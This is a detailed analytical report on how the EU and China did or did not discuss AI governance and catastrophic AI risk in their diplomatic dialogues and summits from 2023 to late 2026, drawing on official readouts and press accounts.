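The best evidence that the EU raised the subject is ANSA's report of Jourová's remarks in Beijing. She argued that "the extreme risks posed by the exponential growth of AI" called for effective multilateral governance. She said dialogue with China was necessary even though the EU's and China's approaches were far apart.

ANSA states explicitly that Jourová discussed human rights with Zhang and other Chinese officials. She told them that the rapid progress of AI required a "clear commitment to defend universal human rights" and referred to a UN report on Xinjiang. The UN human rights office published that report in August 2022. It described a system of mass surveillance in the region and concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity, but China rejected the report.

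The sentence on extreme risks is less clear, because ANSA attributes it to Jourová at the dialogue without specifying whether she was speaking to Zhang or to journalists. She probably used similar words with both, since her officials had promised to raise the subject and she repeated their phrase "extreme risks". On that reading, the subject reached the first of the four levels, where one side raises it.

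Her two messages were awkward to combine, because she was accusing the Chinese state of using AI against its own people while asking it to help control extreme risks that both sides faced. An EU vice-president could hardly have ignored Xinjiang, given the 2021 sanctions and the mood in the European Parliament. But a Chinese official could easily have heard "global governance of AI" as another way of criticising China.

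### How China responded

Only Jourová described a Chinese reply. She told reporters that both sides had agreed to contribute to the process set out by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who was about to appoint an advisory body on AI. She also said China had "expressed a willingness to engage in international fora". ANSA's reporter gave the Beijing dialogue as an example of such a forum, which suggests the phrase meant little more than a readiness to keep talking.

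Supporting a UN advisory body was at most a partial answer, because it did not commit China to von der Leyen's panel or to discussing biological weapons. No account records that Jourová formally proposed the panel to Zhang, so he may never have had to accept or reject it.

Xinhua's English readout does not mention extreme risks, a panel or the UN process. Xia, citing the Chinese government's account, summarises China's message as an offer to share the opportunities of its digital economy. The day after the dialogue, Jourová visited Tsinghua University, where she met specialists in AI, law and social science. According to Tsinghua University's *European Commission Vice-President Visits Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance* (2023), she talked about ethics, education and the role of universities. The university's account mentions neither extreme risks nor the panel.

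Her hosts would have been familiar with the subject. Staff from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research took part in the visit, and the institute's dean, Zhang Ya-Qin, had signed the May statement on extinction. In July 2023, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must keep the ability to halt AI at critical moments. The Chinese accounts of the September visit contain no such language. This suggests that Chinese officials preferred to discuss the risks at the UN, where China has a Security Council veto and many partners among developing countries. Given the earlier statements, it does not show that China thought the risks imaginary.

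Guterres appointed his advisory body on 26 October, with two Chinese experts among its 39 members. He called it "the starting point" in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. A year later the body recommended an international scientific panel on AI, and the UN General Assembly created one by consensus in August 2025. Von der Leyen's idea thus became reality in a form that China accepted, but through the UN rather than the digital dialogue.

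### The AI Act and China's rules on generative AI

The Commission told Zhang's team how the AI Act was progressing, and the Chinese side "shared updates" on its own digital policies. Those updates very likely covered China's Interim Measures for generative AI, although neither account mentions these rules. The measures had taken effect on 15 August, a month before the meeting.

The EU's draft law covered all kinds of AI, and its requirements depended mainly on how people used a system. It would ban a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens, and impose strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as software that selects job applicants. China had written separate rules for particular technologies. Xia points out that these rules treat the algorithm as the basic unit of disclosure and require companies to file details of their algorithms in a public registry. The Interim Measures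 applied to services for the public and exempted systems still in the laboratory. Providers had to use lawful training data, keep out content that threatened the state and uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider also needed a security assessment.

Under the Commission's original draft, a company launching a chatbot in Berlin would mainly have had to tell users that they were talking to a machine, unless a customer used the chatbot for something high-risk such as hiring. To launch it in Chengdu as well, the company would have had to file its algorithm, and officials would have been especially interested in the chatbot's answers to political questions. Neither set of rules specifically required the company to test whether the chatbot could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

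The EU was in the middle of changing this. In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted to add duties for the large models on which chatbots run, but it still had to negotiate with the member states. The category of models with systemic risk entered the law only with the final political deal in December. So when Jourová spoke of extreme risks in September, she had no settled European rule to offer as a starting point, and a shared test for dangerous models would have been a new project for both sides.

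Xia is hopeful about these differences. She argues that both governments worry about disinformation and dependence on American technology, and that even a minimal agreement on generative AI would be "a real breakthrough". But she notes that the EU fears disinformation will manipulate voters, while China fears it will threaten Communist Party rule. She does not list biological weapons or loss of control among the shared concerns. These might have been easier to agree on, because neither government would benefit if someone could use a chatbot to start an epidemic.

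### China's own initiative and the Bletchley summit

A month after Jourová's visit, on 18 October 2023, Xi Jinping announced China's own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative. He was speaking in Beijing at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme of Chinese-backed infrastructure. The initiative called for AI to remain under human control, for testing based on levels of risk and for joint efforts to stop terrorists from misusing the technology. It also supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and it opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' development.

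The initiative is the clearest Chinese text on these dangers from that autumn, but it was not addressed to the EU and did not mention the expert panel. The objection to exclusive groups was probably aimed mainly at US limits on advanced chip exports. It could also apply to von der Leyen's plan to build a global response on the work of the G7.

The EU and China were among the participants who adopted the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, at the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The signatories promised international action on the dangers of certain AI systems, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, as Agence Europe (2023) reported. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional.

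The Bletchley Declaration covered two of the three dangers that EU officials had mentioned in September. It created no legal duties, and the British hosts had led the drafting. Still, it shows that China was willing to sign wording on catastrophic risk as part of a large group. The EU and China could then have repeated a sentence from the declaration at their own summit without negotiating anything new.

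### The summit of 7 December

In *EU-China Summit Ends with Protocol of Divergences*, a 2023 analysis for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, Przychodniak wrote that the leaders met in person for the first time since 2019, with relations at their worst in several years. Von der Leyen and Charles Michel saw Xi first and then Premier Li Qiang. They issued no joint statement with the Chinese leaders. Daily Excelsior's *Post-summit news conferences highlight the divide between China and the EU* reported that the two sides held separate news conferences.

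Von der Leyen gave AI more attention than anyone else. In her opening remarks to Xi, published in IEU Monitoring's *24th EU-China Summit* (2023), she said she wanted more cooperation on global rules for AI. After the talks, she referred to "the big risks of AI" in *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference* and argued that voluntary safeguards were useful for moving quickly but that the world would need binding rules. She mentioned China's initiative alongside the AI Act. She said the two models of governance differed, but both sides had agreed that they "should seek to cooperate on artificial intelligence at the global level".

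In its official press release, which IEU Monitoring reprinted, the EU asked for "a level playing field for artificial intelligence that respects human rights". The release includes neither the big risks von der Leyen raised nor her agreement to cooperate. Michel did not mention AI in *Remarks by President Charles Michel at the press conference*, although he mentioned graphite exports and the treaty on pandemics.

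According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets European Council President Charles Michel* (2023), Xi said the two sides should have "dialogue and cooperation" on AI and "other major issues concerning the future of humanity". The ministry attributes a similar phrase to the EU leaders and says they named climate change and AI together. In this one respect, the Chinese text comes closer to the idea of catastrophic risk than the EU's press release does. But Chinese diplomats often use "the future of humanity" when discussing any large common problem, and Xi did not say how AI might affect that future.

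The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the meeting with Li, *Li Qiang Co-chairs the 24th China-EU Summit* (2023), mentions AI only in a list of subjects on which the EU leaders wanted more cooperation. A separate, long paragraph covers the points both sides agreed on. It does not mention AI, and the global challenges it lists are food security, climate change and public health. Wang Lutong, the ministry's head of European affairs, went through the results that evening in the ministry's *Head of the Department of European Affairs of the Foreign Ministry Gives* (2023). He did not mention AI either. He said another round of the digital dialogue would take place "at an appropriate time" and complained about the electric-vehicle investigation, 5G and de-risking.

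Von der Leyen and Xi almost certainly talked about AI in general, since both sides' accounts mention it and emphasize global cooperation. There is no comparable evidence that they discussed catastrophic risk. The closest is von der Leyen's reference to big risks, which could mean anything from lost jobs to a pandemic. Only she reported an agreement, and she described it as an intention to seek cooperation.

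The war in Ukraine overshadowed the rest of the agenda. Von der Leyen told reporters that China's position on the war would define its relationship with the EU, according to the Wilson Center's *The 2023 EU-China Summit*. The timing was also poor for discussing AI rules, because negotiators in Brussels were in the middle of their final session on the AI Act and did not reach a deal until the next evening.

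China had been more specific with the United States three weeks earlier. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in California to open talks between their governments on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. CSIS noted the contrast with the modest results EU officials expected from their own summit. The public record does not show that the EU asked for similar talks, so it would be wrong to conclude that China refused them.

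### The ICT Dialogue resumes

Officials restarted the ICT Dialogue, as Jourová and Zhang had agreed. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2024), for an EU working party on telecommunications, lists a Commission report on the "EU-China ICT Dialogue of 29 February". The Council issued the agenda on the day of the dialogue, so it shows that the dialogue was planned for that date and that the Commission expected to report on it five days later. The agenda doesn't list the dialogue's topics. The working party was also due to discuss the EU's contribution to the UN advisory body on AI, as a separate item.

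The complaint about industrial data advanced further than Jourová's call to deal with extreme risks, which led to no mechanism between the EU and China. After the December summit, von der Leyen welcomed China's willingness to set up a mechanism for industrial data. Portugal Global's *EU and China cross-border data flows communication mechanism* traces that mechanism to the digital and economic dialogues of September 2023.

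## What place did AI have at the July 2025 summit?

AI had a small place at the summit of 24 July 2025, and only China's accounts of the talks mention it. Xi Jinping offered the EU talks and cooperation on AI, and Premier Li Qiang named AI as a field in which the two sides could do more business. The EU's press release did not mention AI. Neither side wrote about AI as a danger, although EU officials had gone to Beijing in September 2023 intending to discuss its extreme risks.

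### A shorter summit with little preparation

The summit marked fifty years of diplomatic relations, and it was the EU's turn to host. Xi declined to come to Brussels and Beijing offered to send Li, according to The Independent's *Xi Jinping declines invitation to EU-China anniversary summit*. The refusal irritated the Europeans because Xi went to Moscow in May for Russia's Victory Day parade, as Council on Foreign Relations' *China in Europe* (2025) noted. Costa and von der Leyen travelled to Beijing instead. Two weeks beforehand, Bruegel's *Towards an EU-China non-summit?* (2025) predicted that Xi would leave the talks to Li, but he received the visitors himself.

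In June the EU refused to hold the usual pre-summit round of the High-level Economic and Trade Dialogue. The Financial Times linked the refusal to unresolved trade disputes, according to a summary by the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade. China's foreign ministry replied only that the two sides were still in contact on trade, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *EU-China High Level Economic and Trade Dialogue canceled due to lack of*. The digital dialogue had not met since September 2023. But the environment and climate dialogue met in Beijing on 15 July, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Diplomacy In An Age of Disruption* (2025), and climate was the only subject on which the leaders issued a joint text.

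China also asked to cut the summit from two days to one. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *The EU-China summit* (2025), the leaders had planned to spend the second day in Hefei, where much of China's electric-vehicle and AI industry is based. Agence Europe's *EU-China summit in Beijing* described the Hefei programme as a business event and reported that about sixty European and Chinese business representatives met on the fringes of the summit instead. The dropped day was the part of the trip most closely connected with AI, though it would probably have been about factories and investment.

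Senior officials did not mention AI in their accounts of the preparatory meetings. On 2 July Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, held a strategic dialogue in Brussels with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. The EU's account, EEAS's *China* (2025), reports that they discussed trade, rare earths, Ukraine, Taiwan, human rights and the Middle East, and agreed on the importance of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two sides could therefore still agree on wording about a danger of mass harm when a long-standing treaty covered it. The account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the European Union Hold the 13th Round of High-level Strategic* (2025), also omits AI, as do the ministry's readouts of Wang's meetings with the two presidents that day, *President of the European Commission Ursula von der Leyen Meets with Wang* (2025) and *President of the European Council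 António Costa Meets with Wang Yi* (2025).

On 8 July von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the EU had to rebalance economic relations with China, reduce risks and promote diplomacy on global issues, "including climate", according to LaPresse (2025). The German Marshall Fund quotes her as warning of "strategic and systemic risks". She meant the risks China posed to Europe's security and competitiveness, not systemic risk as the AI Act defines it.

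### The EU's press release

The European Council's press release has thirteen paragraphs, and none of them mentions AI.

| Paragraphs | Subject | How the EU presents it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Participants and the anniversary | Background |
| 3–4 | The relationship, global challenges, multilateralism | The EU's view, then an agreement |
| 5 | Russia's war against Ukraine | A discussion, with EU demands |
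| 6–8 | Trade deficit, overcapacity, market access, rare earths | EU complaints |
| 9 | Climate, methane, biodiversity, plastic pollution | Agreements, with EU requests |
| 10 | Cooperation since December 2023 | Joint results |
| 11 | Digital policy | EU complaints |
| 12 | Human rights | EU complaints, and a welcome for the human rights dialogue |
| 13 | Taiwan and the seas around China | EU positions |

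The EU could have mentioned AI in several parts of its release. For example, the leaders agreed to "tackle global challenges", but the only challenge the EU named in that part was climate change.

The paragraph on cooperation lists joint work on emissions trading, the circular economy, regional policy, financial regulation, drug precursors and protected food names. The EU introduced this list with "among other things" and left out the ICT Dialogue of February 2024 and the talks on data flows, so officials may have discussed AI even though it isn't listed. Still, AI's absence suggests that the EU had no result on AI that it wanted to advertise.

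In the digital paragraph, the EU stressed the need for reciprocity because European companies had limited access to China. It repeated its concern about unclear Chinese data rules and malicious cyber activity from China. The cyber complaint was about hacking that the EU had already detected, and the EU did not connect this hacking with AI.

After the December 2023 summit, the EU asked for a level playing field for AI. By July 2025 it had dropped that request, although it had far more to say about AI by then. Two weeks before the summit, the Commission received the final code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Under the code, makers of the most capable models promise to assess whether a model could escape human control, or could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build biological or chemical weapons. The AI Act's duties for these companies began to apply on 2 August, nine days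 after the summit.

Von der Leyen could therefore present a settled European rule on such dangers, which Jourová had lacked in 2023. China also had more reason to hear about it, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in January 2025 that was nearly as good as the best American ones, and Europeans were using it.

### What Costa and von der Leyen said

The EU leaders' own remarks are consistent with the press release. In *Opening remarks by President António Costa at the meeting with President*, Costa (2025) listed the global problems on which the EU wanted to work with China: climate change, biodiversity, health, pandemic preparedness, food security, disaster reduction, debt relief and humanitarian aid. The list does not include AI. It is better evidence of the EU's priorities than the press release, because Costa gave it before the talks with Xi began, so a lack of time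 could not have shortened it. AI might help someone cause a pandemic, but Costa did not make that connection.

*Opening remarks by President von der Leyen with President Costa* (von der Leyen, 2025), delivered before the meeting with Li, covers only trade and climate. At the press conference afterwards, she discussed public procurement, overcapacity, rare earths, Ukraine and climate. She did not mention AI, though she had warned of "the big risks of AI" on the equivalent occasion in December 2023. Agence Europe quotes Costa at the July 2025 press conference only on the need for peace in Ukraine.

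### What Xi and Li offered

Xi made the clearer of the two Chinese offers. He said China was ready for "policy communication and practical cooperation with the EU in the field of artificial intelligence", according to *Xi Jinping Meets with President of the European Council António Costa* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). In the same sentence, he spoke of promoting a multipolar world and inclusive economic globalisation.

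Xi made three proposals for the relationship: mutual respect, economic openness, and support for multilateralism and international rules. He mentioned AI under multilateralism, directly after climate change, rather than under economic openness, where he mentioned a "digital partnership". This suggests that he regarded AI at least partly as a matter of world order. But he said nothing about dangerous models, testing or human control.

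Xi's sentence on AI does not mention safety in the original Chinese either. It contains neither *anquan* (safety or security) nor *fengxian* (risk), according to the Chinese text given beside the English in a collection of EU and China texts on the summit. He used *fengxian* elsewhere, when he criticised the EU's de-risking policy by saying that mutual dependence "is not a risk". His phrase for policy communication, *zhengce goutong*, is also the first of the five official aims of the Belt and Road programme, and Chinese leaders use it with many countries and on many subjects.

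Li's offer that afternoon was more plainly commercial. He hoped to expand economic and trade cooperation in "emerging areas such as artificial intelligence, digital economy and green development", according to Xinhua's account in CGTN's *Chinese premier* (2025). He also asked the EU to treat Chinese investors fairly and without discrimination.

The Chinese texts record no European answer to either offer. In the foreign ministry's account, the EU leaders called Xi's three proposals very important, then named climate change and regional conflicts as common problems. Xi's offer was one clause in a long speech, so this general praise doesn't show that they accepted it. In Xinhua's account of the meeting with Li, the EU leaders offered more cooperation on trade, investment and export controls, and named climate and biodiversity as global challenges.

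China's wording also suggested less danger than in December 2023, when Xi linked AI with "the future of humanity" and its foreign ministry attributed a similar view to the EU leaders. In 2025 the ministry attributed no view on AI to them.

### Why the accounts differ

Xi very probably made the offer. China published it on the day of the summit, when the EU leaders were still in Beijing and could easily have contradicted it. The EU press release does not mention the offer, but this is only weak evidence against it. The release contains EU positions and joint agreements but no positions that China put forward alone, so it would probably have left out an offer on AI that the EU had not accepted.

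Von der Leyen's press statement is more useful evidence, because she reported Chinese positions there when she thought them important. She told journalists that China's leaders had begun to look into overcapacity and were willing to support consumption more, and she acknowledged their efforts to speed up licences for raw materials. She did not describe Xi's words on AI as an opening, which suggests that she did not see them as one.

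Xi's offer may have been mainly a courtesy. He named no office, date or forum, and China did not present AI as a result of the summit. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 25, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), from the next day, gives a long list of what the two sides agreed. The list covers trade, supply chains, multilateralism and climate, but not AI.

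Another of Li's proposals, an "upgraded version" of the two sides' dialogue on export controls, became an agreement within a day. Von der Leyen announced an upgraded supply chain mechanism at her press conference, and the Chinese spokesperson confirmed the following day that both sides had agreed to improve the dialogue. The EU had an urgent reason to accept this proposal, because European factories were short of rare earths and magnets, but it had no comparable reason to accept an undefined offer on AI.

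The EU also had reasons to be wary. Grzegorz Stec of MERICS thought Beijing wanted to weaken the EU's de-risking policy and keep the European market open, according to *EU-China summit exposes deepening tensions*, a DW report by Li (2025). In the same report, Zsuzsa Anna Ferenczy of the Free University of Brussels said the summit let China present itself as a provider of solutions. An offer on AI would serve that purpose without requiring China to give anything up. Beijing's spokesperson also said China hoped the EU would ease its limits on high-tech exports. These limits cover the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines, whose products include the chips used to train AI models. European officials could reasonably have wondered whether "practical cooperation" on AI would lead to a request for such technology.

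Disputes over Ukraine and overcapacity took up much of the summit. In *Opening remarks by President António Costa at the meeting with Premier*, Costa told Li that the morning's talks with Xi had covered Ukraine "at length" but had only "touched upon" trade. He hoped to discuss other areas of cooperation with Li. Von der Leyen later said that the leaders had also discussed overcapacity at length. Relations over Ukraine were especially bad that month. The EU had just imposed sanctions on two Chinese banks for helping Russia, and Wang Yi had reportedly told Kallas that China could not accept a Russian defeat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

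Lack of time can explain why the leaders had no real exchange about AI, but not why Costa left AI out of a list he had brought with him. Most likely, Xi made a general offer that the EU had not sought, and EU leaders had neither a prepared answer nor much interest in giving one. The published texts don't show whether Costa or von der Leyen replied briefly during the meeting.

On this evidence, AI in general reached only the first of the four levels in July 2025, and catastrophic risk reached none. One side raised AI, but no account records an exchange about it. AI had reached a higher level in September 2020, September 2023 and December 2023, when both sides' accounts mentioned it.

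### The following months

Neither side took up Xi's offer when Li and Costa next met, in Kuala Lumpur on 27 October 2025, alongside a meeting of Southeast Asian countries. Li wanted new sources of growth in "green and digital sectors" and in scientific innovation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Meets with President of the European Council Antonio Costa* (2025). AI could fall under either heading, but Li did not mention it or Xi's offer.

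For the EU, following up the summit meant reducing the trade imbalance, which is how Costa used the word "follow-up" in *Press statement by President Costa following his meeting with Chinese Premier*. He also expressed strong concern about new Chinese export controls on raw materials. Both sides had confirmed in July that they would deal with such problems through their improved mechanism, but the dispute still grew within three months.

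The digital dialogue would have been the obvious place to ask what Xi meant, but Bermingham reported that officials had postponed its June 2026 meeting.

### Shanghai, two days after the summit

China presented a much more definite plan for AI outside the summit that week. On the day of the summit, the foreign ministry announced that Li would open the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, as Xinhua's *Chinese premier co-chairs 25th China-EU Summit with EU leaders* (2025) reported. Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference. He warned an audience with many delegates from developing countries about an AI "monopoly" and urged them to join China in writing inclusive rules, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

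Li also spoke in Shanghai about the need to balance development with security. China published an action plan on global AI governance the same day, calling for risk assessments, a system for testing models and the exchange of information about threats. Chinese officials therefore had wording on AI risk ready when Xi met the EU leaders, but left it out of their offer to Europe. China addressed the plan to all countries, in keeping with its earlier preference for discussing these dangers in forums with many countries.

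Xi may have made his offer partly to win European goodwill for the new organisation. The timing fits, and "policy communication" could include explaining the plan. But neither Chinese readout of the summit mentions the organisation, and no European text suggests that Xi or Li described it to the visitors.

The Shanghai proposal became a treaty on 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement places the organisation's headquarters in Shanghai and sets it the aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called its creation an answer to "the call of the Global South".

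AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus and Serbia as European founders, none of which is in the EU. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). In August 2026 the organisation was still settling its leadership and internal rules, so it was too early to tell whether its work on "safe" AI would include biological weapons or loss of control.

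## What happened to the digital dialogue after 2023?

The High-level Digital Dialogue has almost certainly not met since September 2023. The EU and China planned a new round in Beijing for 23 June 2026, but China cancelled it at short notice, shortly before EU leaders were due to debate a tougher policy on Chinese trade. On 29 June, they opened a new ministerial channel on trade, which met again in October. As of 5 December 2026, neither side had announced a new date for the digital talks.

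### Almost three years without a round

The EU and China both published accounts of the first two rounds, but neither has published one of a third. A third round has probably not taken place, since the two sides are unlikely to have kept a meeting between a Commission vice-president and a vice-premier secret.

EU planning papers also suggest that the dialogue had lapsed. The Council of the EU's *Implementing the International Digital Strategy* (2026), a calendar issued on 14 January, lists a "High-Level Digital Dialogue (Ministerial) with China" for 2026 without giving a month or quarter, while the equivalent meeting with Japan has an exact date. The only other entries this vague are a digital economy dialogue with Taiwan and a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Beijing objects to such meetings and such legislation, though no source connects the Taiwan meeting with what happened in June.

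On 4 June the Commission summed up a year of digital diplomacy for EU ministers in the Council of the EU's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026). The paper described ministerial meetings with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, where AI governance was among the topics, and new dialogues with Kenya and Morocco. It also gave the date of a coming meeting with India, 15 July. It did not mention China, although the Beijing meeting was 19 days away. The omission suggests that the Commission expected little from that meeting, but it doesn't prove that officials already doubted it would happen, because the Commission wrote the paper to advertise results with partners.

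Other EU–China meetings continued in these years, some of them at ministerial level.

| Meeting | Date | Who met |
|---|---|---|
| ICT Dialogue | 29 February 2024 (planned date) | Officials |
| Cyber Taskforce | 18 March 2025 | Officials |
| Environment Policy Dialogue | 17 June 2025 | Commissioner and minister |
| Strategic Dialogue | 2 July 2025 | EU foreign policy chief and foreign minister |
| Water Policy Dialogue | 2 February 2026 | Commissioner and minister |
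| High-level Digital Dialogue | 23 June 2026 | Did not take place |

The dates for environment and water come from the EEAS. The Cyber Taskforce was the closest thing to a digital dialogue at the time. Although diplomats had set it up to discuss state behaviour in cyberspace, China used it to raise business conditions. According to *China and the EU Hold the Ninth Meeting of the Cyber Taskforce* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Chinese chair, Wang Lei, called the two sides "digital development partners" and asked for a fair and open environment for companies.

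### The cancelled meeting of June 2026

On 11 June, the Financial Times' *China cancels high-level meetings with EU* reported that Chinese officials had called off two sets of talks in Beijing, the ministerial meeting on digital issues and one with Olof Skoog, deputy secretary-general of the EEAS. According to Bermingham, Skoog was to prepare for a possible visit by Kaja Kallas later in the year.

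The claim that China made the decision comes from unnamed sources. On the same day, Dey reported that Reuters could not immediately verify it. But Bermingham's sources confirmed that the digital meeting would not take place on 23 June and that no new date was in sight, and neither government denied the report.

Neither side gave a public reason. The Commission told the Financial Times that the meetings were "in the process of being rescheduled" and that dialogue was continuing at many levels. It pointed to talks in Brussels two days earlier between its top trade official, Ditte Juul Jørgensen, and China's vice-minister of commerce, Ling Ji. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said only that the two sides were in communication about the "relevant dialogues".

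None of the press reports gives the dialogue's full name or round number. Shi, in the South China Morning Post, calls it a "ministerial-level digital dialogue". The Council's January calendar lists only one ministerial digital meeting with China for 2026, the High-level Digital Dialogue, so the June meeting would have been its third round.

The two sides had not publicly named the co-chairs. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was the obvious EU candidate. She had co-chaired the corresponding meeting with Japan on 5 May, according to the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026). Zhang Guoqing had co-chaired the dialogue for China in 2023 and was still working on the subject.

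Neither side published an agenda, but AI was very likely on it, since it had been on the previous two. A speech by Zhang gives some idea of what he might have said about AI. On 23 July, a month after the dialogue had been due to take place, he opened a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers on digital policy and AI in Chengdu. He spoke about industry, common standards, open-source technology, data flows and a "fair and equitable" system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China stands ready to deepen digital, AI practical cooperation with all parties* (2026). Xinhua's summary does not mention any danger from AI.

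### Why June?

EU foreign ministers were due to debate China on 15 June and the 27 national leaders on 18 and 19 June, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *EU-China dialogue on digital issues postponed*. The Commission wanted the member states to back more frequent use of safeguards (emergency tariffs and quotas against import surges). It also wanted permission to develop a tool that would force companies to rely less on Chinese suppliers.

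The leaders' agenda referred to "competitiveness and global economic challenges" without naming China, and Belgian prime minister Bart De Wever mocked his colleagues for being too afraid to say whom they meant. The Financial Times interpreted the cancellation as a warning to those leaders. EU officials told the newspaper that Beijing was also lobbying member states directly to prevent a joint approach.

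The dates make it plausible that China meant the cancellation as a warning. The digital meeting would have begun four days after the leaders' debate, so China could have waited for the result before deciding whether to receive the Europeans. By cancelling before the debate, it could still hope to influence it.

China had several grounds for complaint that month. The EU was considering an Industrial Accelerator Act and the revised Cybersecurity Act, both of which could shut Chinese companies out of parts of the European market. It had also blocked public funding for imported inverters, the devices that control solar panels, and opened three anti-dumping investigations in June alone. The Commission called a trade deficit of €1 billion a day "unsustainable". No reported complaint from either side was about the safety of AI models.

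### The trade channel that went ahead

China kept up some contact with the EU. Its commerce minister, Wang Wentao, travelled to Brussels, where he and Maroš Šefčovič held the first meeting of the Trade and Investment Consultations on 29 June. Two days earlier, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote that China could handle worse economic ties with the EU, "even to the point of a freeze". Ng (2026), in *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*, calls the text that came out of the meeting the two sides' first joint statement since 2019, although their leaders issued one on climate in July 2025.

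The ministers told officials to start work in the channel's four workstreams. They also agreed to exchange data and monitor trade flows together, and swapped lists of market-access problems, according to the joint text published by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). MOFCOM later announced that ministers would meet once or twice a year.

The new channel's working groups held more than 20 consultations in the first month, according to Xinhua's *China, EU to hold second trade consultation mechanism meeting this autumn* (2026). By comparison, the digital dialogue had met twice in almost six years.

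Ng reports that in Brussels Wang Wentao objected to the draft Cybersecurity Act and the Industrial Accelerator Act, so China made two of its main complaints without a digital dialogue. AI could also enter the channel through export controls. Wang Yiwei, a former Chinese diplomat now at Renmin University, told Ng that controls on semiconductors, AI and dual-use technology would need several rounds of negotiation because the interests were "highly zero-sum in nature". He was talking about who may buy the technology, not whether it is dangerous.

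### The October statement

Wang Wentao and Šefčovič met again in Beijing on 8 and 9 October. The EU and China attached a list of 16 points to their joint statement. Ten are on trade and investment, four on export controls, one on intellectual property and one on reform of the World Trade Organization. None mentions AI, data flows or online platforms.

Two of the points are somewhat related to AI or digital policy. In the seventh, the two sides agree to continue technical exchanges on computer reservation systems, the software that travel agents use to book flights. In the tenth, they agree to explore investment and to discuss "future-oriented" cooperation, a term so broad that it could include AI.

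China's own account is more specific. According to Xinhua's *China, EU reaffirm stable, balanced ties as key trading partners* (2026), a commerce ministry official said the next day that the two sides had agreed on the "significant potential for cooperation" in AI, new energy, services and several other fields. The tenth point may refer to this. But the EU did not endorse that statement, and the official presented AI as a business opportunity, as Li Qiang did when he spoke to the EU leaders in July 2025. The statement is at most evidence that AI was discussed as a commercial subject.

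The same caution applies to the main result, on hybrid cars. In the joint text, the two sides record only an understanding that complies with WTO rules. According to AsiaOne's *China, EU strike deal to halve Chinese hybrid exports* (2026), Šefčovič said the understanding could cut Chinese hybrid exports to the EU by more than half. The Chinese official said it had "effectively safeguarded the actual export interests of Chinese companies".

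The points on export controls, which the EU and China could each use to hurt the other's industry, are more precise. China promised to keep easing licences for rare earths and permanent magnets through a "green channel", and each side agreed to notify the other before adding names to its export-control lists.

### The position in December 2026

The trade ministers plan a video meeting in January 2027 and a third full meeting in March, but the digital dialogue has no date. The Chinese accounts of the October and November meetings do not mention a 26th leaders' summit either, so the July 2025 summit appears to be the latest.

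Finance officials met in Beijing on 23 November for the 17th Economic and Financial Dialogue. Liao Min, the Chinese co-chair, had been on the Chinese team at the first digital dialogue in 2020. This meeting covered the world economy and G20 cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China, EU hold 17th economic, financial dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The EU side said, in Xinhua's words, that it valued "macroeconomic policy communication and practical cooperation" with China. Xi had offered the EU almost the same thing on AI in July 2025, which is a further sign that his phrase was routine.

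The fullest EU–China discussion of AI risks in 2026 took place outside government, at a September round table in Hangzhou between members of two advisory bodies, the European Economic and Social Committee and the China Economic and Social Council. Both sides called for closer cooperation on AI governance and said no country could manage the risks alone, according to Wang Ran (2026), in *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung*. Miao Wei, apparently the former industry minister who signed the 5G declaration of 2015, called for more research on AI safety, police cooperation against cross-border AI-assisted crime, and technology that people can control more easily.

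Much of the Hangzhou discussion was about jobs and social security, and neither body can negotiate for its government. Still, a European employers' representative and a former Chinese minister evidently discussed AI risk without difficulty three months after the ministers' meeting fell through.

### How both sides use issue linkage

The Financial Times noted that both sides often call off meetings to show displeasure. Bruegel described the EU's refusal to hold economic talks before the 2025 summit as "a clear signal of frustration and scepticism". In that case, the talks and the complaint were both about trade. A year later China withheld talks on digital policy, apparently because it was unhappy about trade measures. If that was the motive, this was issue linkage in the full sense, because a dispute about trade blocked talks on AI.

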